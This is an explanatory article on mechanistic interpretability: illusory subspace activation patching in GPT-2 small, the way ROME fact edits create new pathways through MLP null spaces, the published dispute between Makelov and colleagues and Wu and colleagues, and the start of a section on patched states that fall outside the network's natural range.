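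They also derived a direction without using DAS. For each prompt, they computed the gradient of the difference between the name movers' attention to one name and their attention to the other. This gradient is the direction in the residual stream that changes the difference fastest. They averaged the gradients over many prompts, and patching along the average gave an FLDD of 111.5%. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with a typical value of about 0.04 for two random directions. Among the attention heads and MLP layers they examined in layers 5 to 8, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different values along the DAS direction for the two name orders. The DAS direction therefore matches both what the native pathway writes and what it reads. The MLP direction had failed the first of these checks.

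The residual stream is less exposed to the problem because it is a bottleneck. Each layer adds its updates to the stream, so a signal that an earlier layer has written at a token position can reach later layers at that position only through the patched state. A patch along the direction that carries the signal replaces it. The hidden units of an MLP are on a side branch, so the position signal bypasses them in the stream and keeps its base value when they are patched. Patching them can change the answer only by making the MLP add a second signal that outweighs the first, as the dormant unit does in the toy network.

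Patching the whole state is also informative at a bottleneck. Patching the whole residual stream gave an FLDD of 123.6%, which is good evidence that the stream contains the information and that the model uses it. Patching the whole MLP gave an FLDD of −8%.

In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues go further and say that the directions they found in the stream cannot be both causal and dormant, because the stream is a full bottleneck. This would be too strong as a general rule. The hidden layer of their own toy network is also a full bottleneck, since everything that reaches the output passes through its three units, yet one of those units is dormant and can be activated by a patch. The evidence for the stream direction comes from the row-space test and the match with the heads on either side. The bottleneck makes a false result less likely, mainly because so little of the stream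 is disconnected from everything that follows.

### Ruling out overfitting, size and learned content

The direction DAS found might have relied on details of the training sentences, so Makelov and colleagues split their 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places evenly between training and test sets. They also trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third. All the scores above therefore come from sentences with new names and a new structure.

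They had expected that with very little data DAS would find working directions in every layer, and they tested this with a training set of only two names and one template. DAS did overfit, scoring much higher on the training sentences than on the full test set. But the directions in layers far from the position signal had only small effects, so overfitting was not enough to produce a strong direction in every layer.

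The MLP might also represent position in a subspace larger than a single direction, so Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find 100-dimensional subspaces. In the MLP, the FLDD rose to 62% and the interchange accuracy to 13%. They then split each of the 100 basis vectors into its null-space and row-space parts and patched all 200 parts together. This is the higher-dimensional form of patching the plane that contains n and q. Each part takes its own source value, so a difference in the null space can no longer cause a change in the row space. The FLDD fell to 17% and the interchange accuracy to 2%, even though the new subspace contained the old one.

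The residual stream passed the same test. Its 100-dimensional subspace had an FLDD of 190% and an interchange accuracy of 89%, and its 200-dimensional subspace had 200% and 86%. The null space in this comparison was defined by the query matrix of one name mover, L9H9.

The last control addresses the possibility that the layer 8 MLP has learned to process name positions in some way that earlier work missed. Makelov and colleagues generated an MLP with random weights and biases, scaled so that its output matched the real layer's in size. Replacing the real layer with it might have made the model produce nonsense, so they ran it alongside. They trained DAS on the random MLP's hidden units, computed how much the patch changed the random MLP's output, and added that change to the real layer's output.

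The direction Makelov and colleagues found in the random MLP lowered the logit difference even more than the one in the trained layer. Random weights cannot have learned anything about name positions. The random layer only had to pass some trace of the position signal to its hidden units and be able to write in any direction in the residual stream. They conclude that the direction exists more because of where the layer is in the network than because of what the layer contains.

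The trained layer may still play a part in the task, but a successful patch there is very weak evidence that it does, because the patch would have succeeded either way.

Alongside v = (n + q)/√2, the MLP layer contains the direction (n − q)/√2. Patching along it changes the output by −½(n·Δ)Wq, the exact opposite of the change from patching along v. One could therefore say that the layer has two position signals that cancel in ordinary runs, and that the patch changes only one of them, so they no longer cancel. The algebra is the same under either description, but Makelov and colleagues prefer to say that the layer is not involved, partly because strong signals that cancel almost perfectly seem unlikely to be common, and partly because the same pair of directions appears in a layer with random weights.

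### Why other MLP layers should contain such directions

If the effect depends on a layer's position, it should be common. Makelov and colleagues expect it wherever an early component A communicates with a later component B through the residual stream and an MLP between them takes no part in the task. Published circuits often have this form because they tend to use a small share of a model's components, and the components that communicate are often several layers apart.

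The argument assumes a feature with two values, such as which name comes first, and a direction r in the residual stream that carries the feature from A to B. States with different values of the feature differ along r, and changing the value along r changes the model's answer to match. The argument also requires the MLP between A and B to have a dormant direction and a disconnected direction along which activations differ with the feature.

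If the down-projection W has full rank, its outputs can point in any direction in the stream, so some combination of hidden units produces the feature direction r. The pseudoinverse W⁺ gives one such combination, since W(W⁺r) = r. Makelov and colleagues computed the 100 smallest singular values of W in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and found almost all well above zero, which indicates full rank. Moving the hidden state along W⁺r will therefore write the feature into the stream. This direction is dormant because, by assumption, the MLP does not normally write the feature.

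The disconnected direction takes more work. The MLP's first matrix also has full rank, so the feature is still present in the signals that enter the hidden units. GPT-2 then applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that strongly compresses negative values and could destroy the distinction. Makelov and colleagues ran three tests on GPT-2 small to see whether it does:

- They chose random directions in the stream and trained a linear regression to recover each state's value along them from the MLP's hidden units. On held-out data it explained 71% of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points.
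- They added or subtracted a small random vector in the stream and trained a classifier on the hidden units to tell which they had done. When the vector was 10% as long as the state, the classifier was right 99.6% of the time. At 1% it was right 87% of the time, at 0.1% it was right 83% of the time, and at 0.01% it was right 69% of the time.
- They tested whether the feature survives in the null space of W in particular, which the other two tests do not establish.

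For the third test, let x be the input to the hidden units and let f(x) be the result of applying GELU and keeping only the part in the null space. They compared four states at a time and asked whether

(f(x₁) − f(x₂))·(f(x₃) − f(x₄)) ≈ λ(x₁ − x₂)·(x₃ − x₄)

for some positive constant λ. These products fix the distances and angles between states, so if the relation held exactly, f would preserve the arrangement of the states apart from its scale. Makelov and colleagues prove that any two groups that a flat boundary separates before f would then remain separable after it. With 250,000 sets of four states per layer, a straight line explained about 80% of the variance or more in every layer except layer 0.

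These tests make it plausible that both directions exist in most MLP layers of GPT-2 small. But the proof requires the relation to hold exactly, and a fit of 80% leaves room for a weak feature to disappear. The tests also measure whether the feature is detectable, and a patch needs more than that. Scaled to length 1, the dormant direction is q = W⁺r/‖W⁺r‖, so Wq = r/‖W⁺r‖, and the patch moves the stream along r by

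½(n·Δ)/‖W⁺r‖.

A classifier can separate two groups of states that lie very close together, but if n·Δ is small, the patch will hardly move the stream. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the patch may have a smaller effect than changing the feature in the input. The argument therefore supports the existence of these directions more strongly than it supports any particular effect size.

This account also predicts where in the network the directions should work, and the name task partly tests this. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS separately on the MLP in each layer. The FLDD was highest in layer 8, high in neighbouring layers, and low elsewhere. In layer 8 and its neighbours, some S-inhibition heads have already written the signal and some name movers have yet to read it. The result matches the prediction, although it comes from one task in one model.

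A successful patch is also less trustworthy when many layers allow one. If every MLP between A and B contains a direction that appears to carry the feature, and all of these directions are real, then every one of these layers takes part in the computation. Circuits generally use few of a model's components, so Makelov and colleagues think it more likely that at least some of the directions are illusory. They acknowledge that this does not show whether the direction in any particular layer is illusory.

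In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues describe their argument that the effect is common as informal. They demonstrated the effect directly in only two settings, the name task and factual recall in GPT-2 XL.

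## Editing facts in layers that do not store them

The factual-recall experiments in GPT-2 XL are also relevant to fact editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual prompt. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the success of an edit is almost unrelated to whether patching locates the fact in the edited layer. This is puzzling because it seems reasonable to edit the layer that stores the fact. Makelov and colleagues explain the result by showing that an edit can create a new pathway through a layer that did not store the fact.

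### Where tracing places a fact and where an edit works

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. The source run uses a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The base run uses the same prompt but adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". The experimenter then copies one state from the source run into the base run and measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

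Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token. To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which writes a new fact into one of these layers.

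Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. The facts come from CounterFact, a dataset that gives a false answer alongside each true one. For each fact and layer, they measured what share of the lost probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs in a window of five adjacent layers. They then used ROME to write the false answer o′ into the model at nine different layers, one at a time, and computed the rewrite score,

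[p_after(o′) − p_before(o′)] / [1 − p_before(o′)],

which is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the model becomes certain of the false answer.

If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, the rewrite score should be higher for facts that tracing locates in the edited layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

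ROME's high success rate makes these figures harder to interpret. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at the other layers except the last, so within most layers there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the pattern also held when Hase and colleagues scored paraphrases of the edited prompt, where scores varied more. The layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in those scores, and tracing added just 2.4 points. The high scores also need explaining, because tracing locates many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing layer 6 changes nearly all of them.

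They tried several ways to recover the expected relationship. They restricted the analysis to the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added 0.2 points for those facts. They also changed the goal of the edit, for instance to erase the fact or strengthen it. The version closest to causal tracing trains the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. Across all these goals and four editing methods, tracing never added more than 3.2 points.

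Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do, and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. The two papers disagree on how surprising this would be. Both cite 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues on reordering a transformer's layers, but Meng and colleagues cite it as evidence that reordering changes little, while Hase and colleagues cite it as evidence that reordering can do great damage.

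### How ROME changes a layer

ROME treats the down-projection W of an MLP layer as a lookup table. A hidden state k that represents the subject acts as the key, and the layer's output Wk is the value stored under it. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the key. ROME runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings and averages the layer's hidden states at the name's last token.
2. Find the new value. Gradient descent looks for a vector z that makes the model give the new answer when z replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to the way the model continues "[subject] is a".
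3. Change the weights so that the key k produces the value z.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + abᵀ, with a = z − Wk and b = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where C is the average of hhᵀ over hidden states h from Wikipedia text. The change abᵀ has rank one, which means that whatever it adds to the layer's output is a multiple of the single vector a. For a hidden state h, it adds (b·h)a. Since b·k = 1, the output for the key becomes Wk + a = z. For other states the edit should add as little as possible, and Makelov and colleagues prove that ROME's choice of b minimises the total variance of the addition if hidden states follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C.

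The vector b determines what the edit reads from the hidden state, and a determines what it writes to the residual stream. The edit can read directions that W ignores. For example, suppose a layer has two hidden units and one output, with W = (1 0), so that the second unit has no effect. Let k = (1, 3), for which the output is 1, and let the desired output be z = 3. If C is the identity matrix, then a = 2, b = (0.1, 0.3) and W′ = (1.2 0.6). The new output is 1.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 3, of which 1.8 comes from the second unit, which had no effect before the edit.

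### Changing a fact with a one-dimensional patch

Makelov and colleagues first tested whether an ordinary patch could change a fact through a hidden pathway. They took 40 pairs of CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly. The two facts in each pair share one of eight relations, such as the location of a landmark. For each pair, they used DAS to search for a single direction in an MLP layer's hidden units that would make the model give the source fact's answer on the base prompt. They patched from the last token of the source subject to the last token of the base subject.

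Patching along the learned direction very often changed the answer, but patching only the part of the direction in the row space of the down-projection had no effect. Patching the layer's whole hidden state had a negligible effect on the logit difference between the two answers. The name task showed the same pattern in a weaker form.

Makelov and colleagues report in the conference version that the difference between the two subjects' hidden states also lay mostly along the disconnected part of the learned direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Its similarity with the row-space part, which changes the answer, can therefore be at most about 0.4, so the row-space part is relatively dormant.

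The whole-state result is less conclusive here than on the name task. Meng and colleagues think that several middle layers each add some information about a subject, which is why causal tracing usually restores several layers at once. Patching a single MLP layer might therefore have little effect even if that layer stores part of the fact. The loss of the effect in the row space is better evidence of a hidden pathway, because it concerns the patch that worked.

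### Turning a patch into an edit

Any such patch can be converted into a rank-one edit. A patch along v into the base state h_b adds (v·Δ)Wv to the layer's output, where Δ is again the difference between the source and base states. An edit with

a = (v·Δ)Wv and b·h_b = 1

adds (b·h_b)a = a, which is the same vector. If b also follows ROME's formula, with h_b as the key, this is the edit ROME would make to produce the patched output.

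The match is exact only at the patched token, because a patch affects one token in one run, while an edit stays in the weights and acts at every token. Makelov and colleagues therefore applied the edits and found almost the same logit differences and success rates as with the original patches.

An edit can succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, because if a patch changes the answer through a hidden pathway in that layer, some rank-one edit there also changes it. Makelov and colleagues do not consider the edit itself illusory, since editing is supposed to alter the model. But its success does not show that the layer stored the fact.

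### Turning an edit into an intervention on one direction

Makelov and colleagues also went the other way and looked for an intervention on hidden states that imitates a given ROME edit. An ordinary patch cannot usually add enough to the output, because its direction v has length 1. They therefore let v have any length and used

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

This adds −(v·h)Wv to the layer's output, exactly as the rank-one edit W − (Wv)vᵀ would. Like patching, it changes h only along v, but it does not take a value from a source run.

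To imitate ROME, −(v·h)Wv must be close to (b·h)a for typical hidden states. The same vector v must therefore write in the direction of a and read approximately what b reads. The solution has the form

v = αW⁺a + u,

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, α is a positive number and u is any vector in the null space of W. The first term ensures that the intervention writes in the right direction, since Wv = αa. Because W removes u, changing u has no effect on that direction, but it does change v·h, the quantity that the intervention reads. The null-space part is thus a free variable, and the optimisation uses it to make v·h track −(b·h)/α as closely as possible.

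In the example with two hidden units, a = 2 and W⁺a = (2, 0). With α = 0.1, the row-space part of v is (0.2, 0), and u = (0, −3) makes the intervention read the second unit as the edit does. For h = k = (1, 3),

v·k = 0.2 × 1 − 3 × 3 = −8.8,

and the intervention adds 8.8 × 0.2 = 1.76 to the output. ROME adds 2. Without u, the intervention adds −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04, so it has almost no effect and even moves the output slightly the wrong way.

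The same thing happened in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues built an intervention for each ROME edit. In layers 20 to 35, the intervention and the edit had very similar rewrite scores and added very similar total variance to the layer's output. When the researchers removed the null-space part of v, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

Part of that fall follows from how Makelov and colleagues construct v. Its row-space part is a fixed multiple of W⁺a, which depends on what the edit writes and cannot be adjusted to recognise the subject. On its own, this part would probably fail for most edits. But they also found that v and b lie along nearly the same line in many layers. If b relied heavily on other row-space directions to recognise the subject, v could not have matched it so well. Together, the two results are good evidence that the ROME edits in these layers mainly use information that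 the original down-projection discarded.

### How much of the puzzle this explains

On this account, editing can work wherever a layer's hidden units carry information about the subject and later layers can still use what the layer writes. A layer can meet both conditions without having stored the fact. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer matters far more than the tracing effect. It also suggests why ROME did worse at the last layer of GPT-J. No attention layer follows it, so what it writes at the subject's last token cannot reach the later position where the model gives its answer.

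The experiments show that an edit can work by a route it creates, but not that every successful edit does. The close match covers layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, while causal tracing found the strongest effect of a single state at layer 15. The match therefore applies mainly to later layers, where successful edits are most puzzling, and does not explain how edits work in the layers that seem to store the facts. Hase and colleagues also found almost no relationship between tracing results and editing success when they edited GPT-J by fine-tuning. The equivalence does not directly cover those edits, because fine-tuning is not limited to a rank-one change.

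Unreliable tracing could also account for some of the missing correlation. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing located the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. If the location shifts this much between phrasings of one fact, it would be a poor predictor of the best layer to edit, whatever pathway the edit used.

Tracing and editing do agree in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream still worked well in later layers where the tracing effect had declined. We would expect Dream's result if edits can create their own pathways. The high correlation in LLaDA does not rule this out, since both measures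 could depend on a layer's position. These correlations compare whole layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing predicts editing success for individual facts within a layer.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports a ROME edit that changed the verb after "the authors" from "are" to "is". The edit did not affect other subjects, such as "the pilots", so it had not changed a general rule of agreement. A rank-one edit should behave this way if b responds to one subject's hidden state and a promotes a particular word, but an edit to a pathway the model already used could be just as narrow. To tell these explanations apart, one could remove the null-space part of b from the edit and see whether the new answer survives.

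## The dispute over whether these effects are illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra behind these results but reject the word "illusion". They think a direction like the one in GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP shows how the network distributes information, and that interpretability methods should be able to find it. They also agree that such directions will be common. The dispute is about whether an experimenter who finds such a direction is wrong to treat it as a representation.

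Geiger, the DAS paper's lead author, helped write parts of the original article, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda commented on a draft of the reply before it appeared in January 2024.

### Natural differences in the null space

Let v_null and v_row be the parts of a patched direction v that lie in the null space and row space of the next matrix W. Since Wv_null = 0, patching along v changes the layer's output by

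(v_null·Δ)Wv_row + (v_row·Δ)Wv_row.

Wu and colleagues call the first term the illusion effect. Patching along v_row alone removes this term, and Makelov and colleagues treat a direction as illusory if that removes most of the patch's effect.

The first term is zero only if the base and source states do not differ along v_null, or if v has no row-space part. Wu and colleagues see no reason to expect either condition to hold for a faithful direction. Earlier layers determine how the states vary between inputs, and W determines which of these variations matter. Nothing in the network keeps the variation out of W's null space, which is large in an MLP layer. A feature that the layer used would therefore normally produce large variation in the null space too. A test that penalises null-space parts could reject the network's own representation of the feature.

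The toy network with three hidden units, h = x(1, 0, 1) and y = (0, 2, 1)·h, is an extreme case. All its hidden states lie on the line through (1, 0, 1), and 90% of that vector's squared length is in the null space of the output weights.

Wu and colleagues also say that patches stay within the range of natural states by construction, but this is true only of whole-state patching. The two patched states in the earlier example, (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1), are both off the line.

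### A counterexample and a question of length

To show that the test rejects good explanations, Wu and colleagues apply it to the direction (0, 0, 1), the third unit of the toy network. Makelov and colleagues accept this direction as the one that carries the input to the output, and they reject (1, 1, 0)/√2 as illusory. But the null space of the output weights is a plane that contains (0, −1, 2) as well as (1, 0, 0), so the accepted direction also has a null-space part:

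(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).

With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input, as before, Δ = (4, 0, 4), and patching along (0, 0, 1) gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues then patch along the row-space part alone:

v_row·Δ = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8,

h_p = (1, 0, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (1, 0.32, 1.16),

y = 2 × 0.32 + 1.16 = 1.8.

The output rises by 0.8 instead of 4, so the patch has lost 80% of its effect. By this test, the direction counts as an illusion, even though everyone accepts it.

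The loss comes from the length of v_row, which is 0.45. The formula h_b + v(v·Δ) replaces the state's value along v only if v has length 1. For a shorter vector, it moves the state only part of the way to the source value, and the fraction is the square of the vector's length, here 20%. Scaled to length 1, the row-space part is r = (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the calculation becomes

r·Δ = 4/√5,

h_p = (1, 0, 1) + (0, 1.6, 0.8) = (1, 1.6, 1.8),

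y = 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5.

A network with one output has only one row-space direction, so the rejected direction has the same r and also gives 5. All the outputs below can be calculated from the toy network's weights, but Wu and colleagues report only those for the unscaled patch of the accepted direction.

| Direction | Patch along the direction | Patch along its row-space part, unscaled | Patch along its row-space part, length 1 |
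|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), accepted | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, rejected | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

In a footnote, Wu and colleagues note that the original code scales both parts to length 1, and claim that this makes the illusion effect even larger. The arithmetic shows the opposite, since scaling reduces the gap between the two patches from 3.2 to 0. They may have put the scaled vectors into the formula for the illusion effect, which then gives 8. But that formula measures the gap only when v_null and v_row add up to v, which they no longer do after scaling.

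The counterexample therefore fails, but correcting it shows a different weakness in the row-space test, which passes the direction that Makelov and colleagues constructed as their example of an illusion. In this network, the test would pass any direction that affects the output, because r·h is the output divided by √5 and patching along r therefore copies the source output.

The test has more power in GPT-2 small, where the row space has 768 dimensions. A short calculation shows what it checks there. Let v = n cos α + r sin α, where n is in the null space, r is in the row space, and both have length 1. Patching along v changes the layer's output by

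sin α [(n·Δ) cos α + (r·Δ) sin α] Wr,

and patching along r changes it by (r·Δ)Wr. If r·Δ is not zero, the two changes are equal when

(n·Δ)/(r·Δ) = cos α / sin α,

which means that the states differ along n and r in the same ratio as v combines them. A large natural difference in the null space does not make a direction fail, as long as v contains the two parts in proportion. For the accepted direction in the toy network, both ratios are 2.

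The learned direction in layer 8, v, combines the two parts in a ratio of about 0.9 (0.65/0.75). If the logit difference responds in proportion to the patch, the fall in FLDD from 46.7% to 13.5% implies that the states differ about six times as much along n as along r. The learned direction therefore contains far more of r than the natural difference does. Wu and colleagues are right that natural variation can lie partly in null spaces, but this does not explain the result in GPT-2 small.

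### Two descriptions of one network

Another argument in the reply does not depend on how anyone scales the vectors. Wu and colleagues rewrite the toy network by replacing its first two units with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The three units now hold x/√2, −x/√2 and x, and their output weights are √2, √2 and 1. The network computes

y = x − x + x.

The supposedly illusory direction is now the first unit, which carries a copy of the input on every run. The second unit cancels this copy, and the third carries another copy, so none of the units is dormant in this description. Replacing either positive copy with the source input x′ makes the output x′, so both patches succeed for the same reason.

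Wu and colleagues consider both descriptions correct. More than one way of matching an algorithm to a network may pass the same set of interventions, and they expect this to happen most often when the network is complex and the algorithm is simple. Matching every hidden unit to the algorithm, instead of just one, could narrow the choice. For example, patching the second unit from 5 into 1 gives 1 − 5 + 1 = −3 in the rewritten network but has no effect in the original.

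Makelov and colleagues had already found a change of basis that reverses the roles completely. Their new directions are

d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2, d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6, d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3.

Here d₁ carries the input to the output, d₂ is disconnected and d₃ is dormant. By arithmetic, the original third unit is now

(0, 0, 1) = −0.82 d₂ + 0.58 d₃,

a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one, which is the recipe for an illusory direction. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network and say that they use it only for exposition.

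Makelov and colleagues deny that the same is true of a transformer. In the name task, the residual stream carries the position signal past the layer 8 MLP, as the third unit of the toy network carries the input past the other two. To make the MLP direction look like the real carrier, one would have to define new units that mix the MLP's hidden activations with the stream. Makelov and colleagues object to this because earlier studies found that different kinds of component have different roles. Attention heads are mainly responsible for tasks that rearrange text from the prompt, while MLP layers contribute to recalling facts and common word pairs. Explanations that mix the two kinds of component would probably be less simple and less principled.

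This answers their own change of basis but not the reply's, which combines only the first two units and leaves the third unchanged. The corresponding step in GPT-2 small would stay inside the MLP and yield two position signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues' only arguments against that reading are their earlier ones, which are based on the random MLP and on how unlikely near-perfect cancellation is. They concede that whole components do partially cancel, as with the negative name movers.

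### Whether 4.2% is a finding

Wu and colleagues also think that the search in the layer 8 MLP failed. Patching along the learned direction had an interchange accuracy of 4.2%, while GPT-2 small completes 91.6% of the prompts correctly. In their earlier work on Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions, interchange accuracy was around 85% even on prompts unlike those used for training. If 4.2% means that DAS found no relevant structure, there is no illusion to explain, because nobody should have taken the direction for a representation of name position.

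Patching the whole residual stream at the same point reversed only 54.8% of the answers, so the task accuracy of 91.6% is a demanding standard. But 4.2% is low even compared with 54.8%.

Makelov and colleagues relied on FLDD instead, and Wu and colleagues object that it can be large when behaviour hardly changes. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the wrong one 0.495. A patch that lowers the right name's probability to 0.5025 halves the logit difference, so the FLDD is about 50%, although the model still gives the same answer with almost the same confidence.

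A ratio with a small denominator does have this weakness, but GPT-2 small clearly favours the right name on the name task. On an average prompt, the patch cut the odds in favour of that name from about 27:1 to about 6:1.

Wu and colleagues then ran their own search for the position signal in GPT-2 small. They trained DAS on 200 pairs of prompts to find a single direction at each of seven places in every layer, and tested it on a sentence template not used in training. The direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached an interchange accuracy of about 70%, and the one in the MLP's hidden units reached 4%, much as in the original experiments. To trace where the signal enters the stream, they compared places within layer 8 and found an interchange accuracy of about 11% at the layer's input, 48% at the output of its attention heads and 69% at the layer's output. A single direction across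 all 16 tokens before the last reached only 3% at layer 7, so the signal does not seem to be spread over the earlier tokens.

The MLP's input and output both scored 0% in every layer. If the layer normally passed the signal on, the signal would have to appear in its output, so patching the output should work at least as well as patching the hidden units. But a patch that depends on the down-projection's null space can work only before the down-projection. We would therefore expect a hidden pathway to produce a gap like the one between 4% and 0%, though this gap is too small to prove much.

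The results for single attention heads make it hard to use interchange accuracy as the only standard. DAS scored 0% on each head in layer 8 individually, including heads 6 and 10, which are S-inhibition heads. Wu and colleagues then trained DAS on all the heads in the layer together, leaving out one at a time, and the score fell most when they left out head 6 or head 10. Even on these two heads together, DAS scored below 20%. Wu and colleagues infer that the signal is distributed over many heads, not that heads 6 and 10 are irrelevant.

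That inference is reasonable, but it also means that a score near zero does not always mean the search failed. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference for this reason. The MLP direction differs from the S-inhibition heads in other ways. For example, it depends on the null space, and patching the whole layer fails.

### Objections to the other evidence

Makelov and colleagues compared how far apart the activations for the two name orders lie along the null-space and row-space parts of the learned direction. Wu and colleagues reply that the distribution of activations is weak evidence about causes. They cite a study of GPT-2 XL in which neurons whose activity closely followed a concept had little or no effect on tasks that use it. This objection would be serious if the comparison were the only evidence, but Makelov and colleagues also patched along each part. Moreover, an activation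 that follows a concept without affecting the output is what Makelov and colleagues mean by a disconnected direction.

The objections to the factual-recall experiment are stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to produce one fixed answer. Any model that returns the source answer fits the algorithm "return the source answer", and many directions could probably produce that answer without generalizing to other facts. Wu and colleagues would instead train a direction on many facts and test it on new ones.

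This makes the experiment poor evidence about what DAS finds under good conditions. It matters less for the claim about mechanism, because the patches did change the answers and stopped working when their null-space parts were removed, even if they would not have worked for other facts. The name task does not have this flaw because it used separate test sentences.

### What changed in the conference version

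Geiger is listed as an author on both the reply criticising the original paper and the version of that paper published at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference.

The conference version keeps "illusion" in its title and reports the same scores, but some of its wording is more cautious. Makelov and colleagues now attribute the problem to "naïve approaches to subspace interventions" and contrast it with finding a variable that the model uses in a wide range of contexts. They add that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Wu and colleagues say something similar about factual recall, but this explanation fits the name task less well, because the direction found there worked on new sentences.

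They also moved the toy network to an appendix and gave its dormant unit an output weight of −2, which reverses a sign in the patched direction and changes nothing else. They still call it obvious there that the third unit carries the signal, but they also write that the other direction "fully mediates the information flow", which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' view.

The published paper drops the discussion passage on why the effect deserves to be called an illusion, in which Makelov and colleagues had admitted that a true mechanistic explanation is hard to define. It also drops the argument about component boundaries, and its appendix on the toy network omits the change of basis that prompted that argument. As a result, the toy example looks less ambiguous than it does in the longer version.

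The definition of interchange accuracy changed too, although the numbers did not. In the longer version, it is the share of patches after which the model predicts the repeated name. In the conference version, it is the share of prompts on which the patch reverses the order of the two names' logits. The two measures can differ because a third word may score higher than both names. On unpatched prompts, GPT-2 small ranks the correct name above the other about 99% of the time but predicts it only about 91% of the time. The caption to the conference version's table of results also wrongly gives 100% as the FLDD for no change, which the text defines as 0%.

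### Component boundaries and the standard of success

Whether the row-space test separates the two directions in the toy network depends on where one component ends and the next begins, even though the weights and hidden states stay the same. If the three units form one layer, both directions pass. If the first two units are instead an MLP and the third is the residual stream, the MLP's output weights are (0, 2), and the row-space part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 is the second unit alone, which is 0 on every input. Patching along it leaves the output at 1, so the direction fails. Patching the third unit, now a separate component with no null space, still gives 5.

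In a transformer, this decision is less arbitrary than in the toy network, since GELU acts on each hidden unit of the MLP separately and the residual stream bypasses it. But the stream after the layer is the sum of the stream before it and Wh, where h is the vector of hidden activations. This sum is linear in both the earlier stream and h, and the two can mathematically be treated as one long vector. Makelov and colleagues defend the usual boundaries because they lead to simpler explanations, but grant that explanations based on components need not take precedence over those based on subspaces.

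Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by whether interventions make the network behave as the algorithm predicts, and they trust it more the closer interchange accuracy comes to 100%. Makelov and colleagues also want evidence about what writes to a direction and what reads from it, and they recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream.

One result in the reply shows how much these standards differ. Wu and colleagues looked for the right name itself in the combined output of layer 9's attention heads, before the layer mixes them. Patching the whole state there gave an interchange accuracy of 0%, while patching a 20-dimensional subspace found by DAS gave 13%. They report this as a new alignment that ordinary patching had missed. In the layer 8 MLP, Makelov and colleagues took the same pattern, in which a subspace patch worked and the whole-state patch failed, as a sign that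 the subspace was illusory.

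## Patched states that fall outside the network's natural range

Much of the disagreement about GPT-2 small is over whether the network could produce a patched state by itself. Grant and colleagues published a general account of this question in November 2025 and presented it as an oral at ICLR 2026. They call a patched state divergent if it lies outside the set of states the network reaches on ordinary inputs, or if it switches a ReLU unit that natural inputs of the target class (the class whose answer the patch should produce) never switch.

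A patched state can fall outside the network's natural range by moving along a dormant direction. It can also do so when every coordinate has an ordinary value, if the network never produces those values together.

### Combining two natural states

Suppose that the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius r, with the origin at its centre. Patching the first coordinate takes that coordinate from the source state and keeps the second from the base state:

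h_s = (s₁, s₂), h_b = (b₁, b₂), h_p = (s₁, b₂).

The patched state is √(s₁² + b₂²) from the centre. Because both original states lie in the disc, s₁² + s₂² and b₁² + b₂² are at most r², but neither condition keeps s₁² + b₂² below r². Take h_s = (r, 0) and h_b = (0, r), which both lie on the edge. The patched state is then (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = √2·r,

about 41% further out than any natural state.

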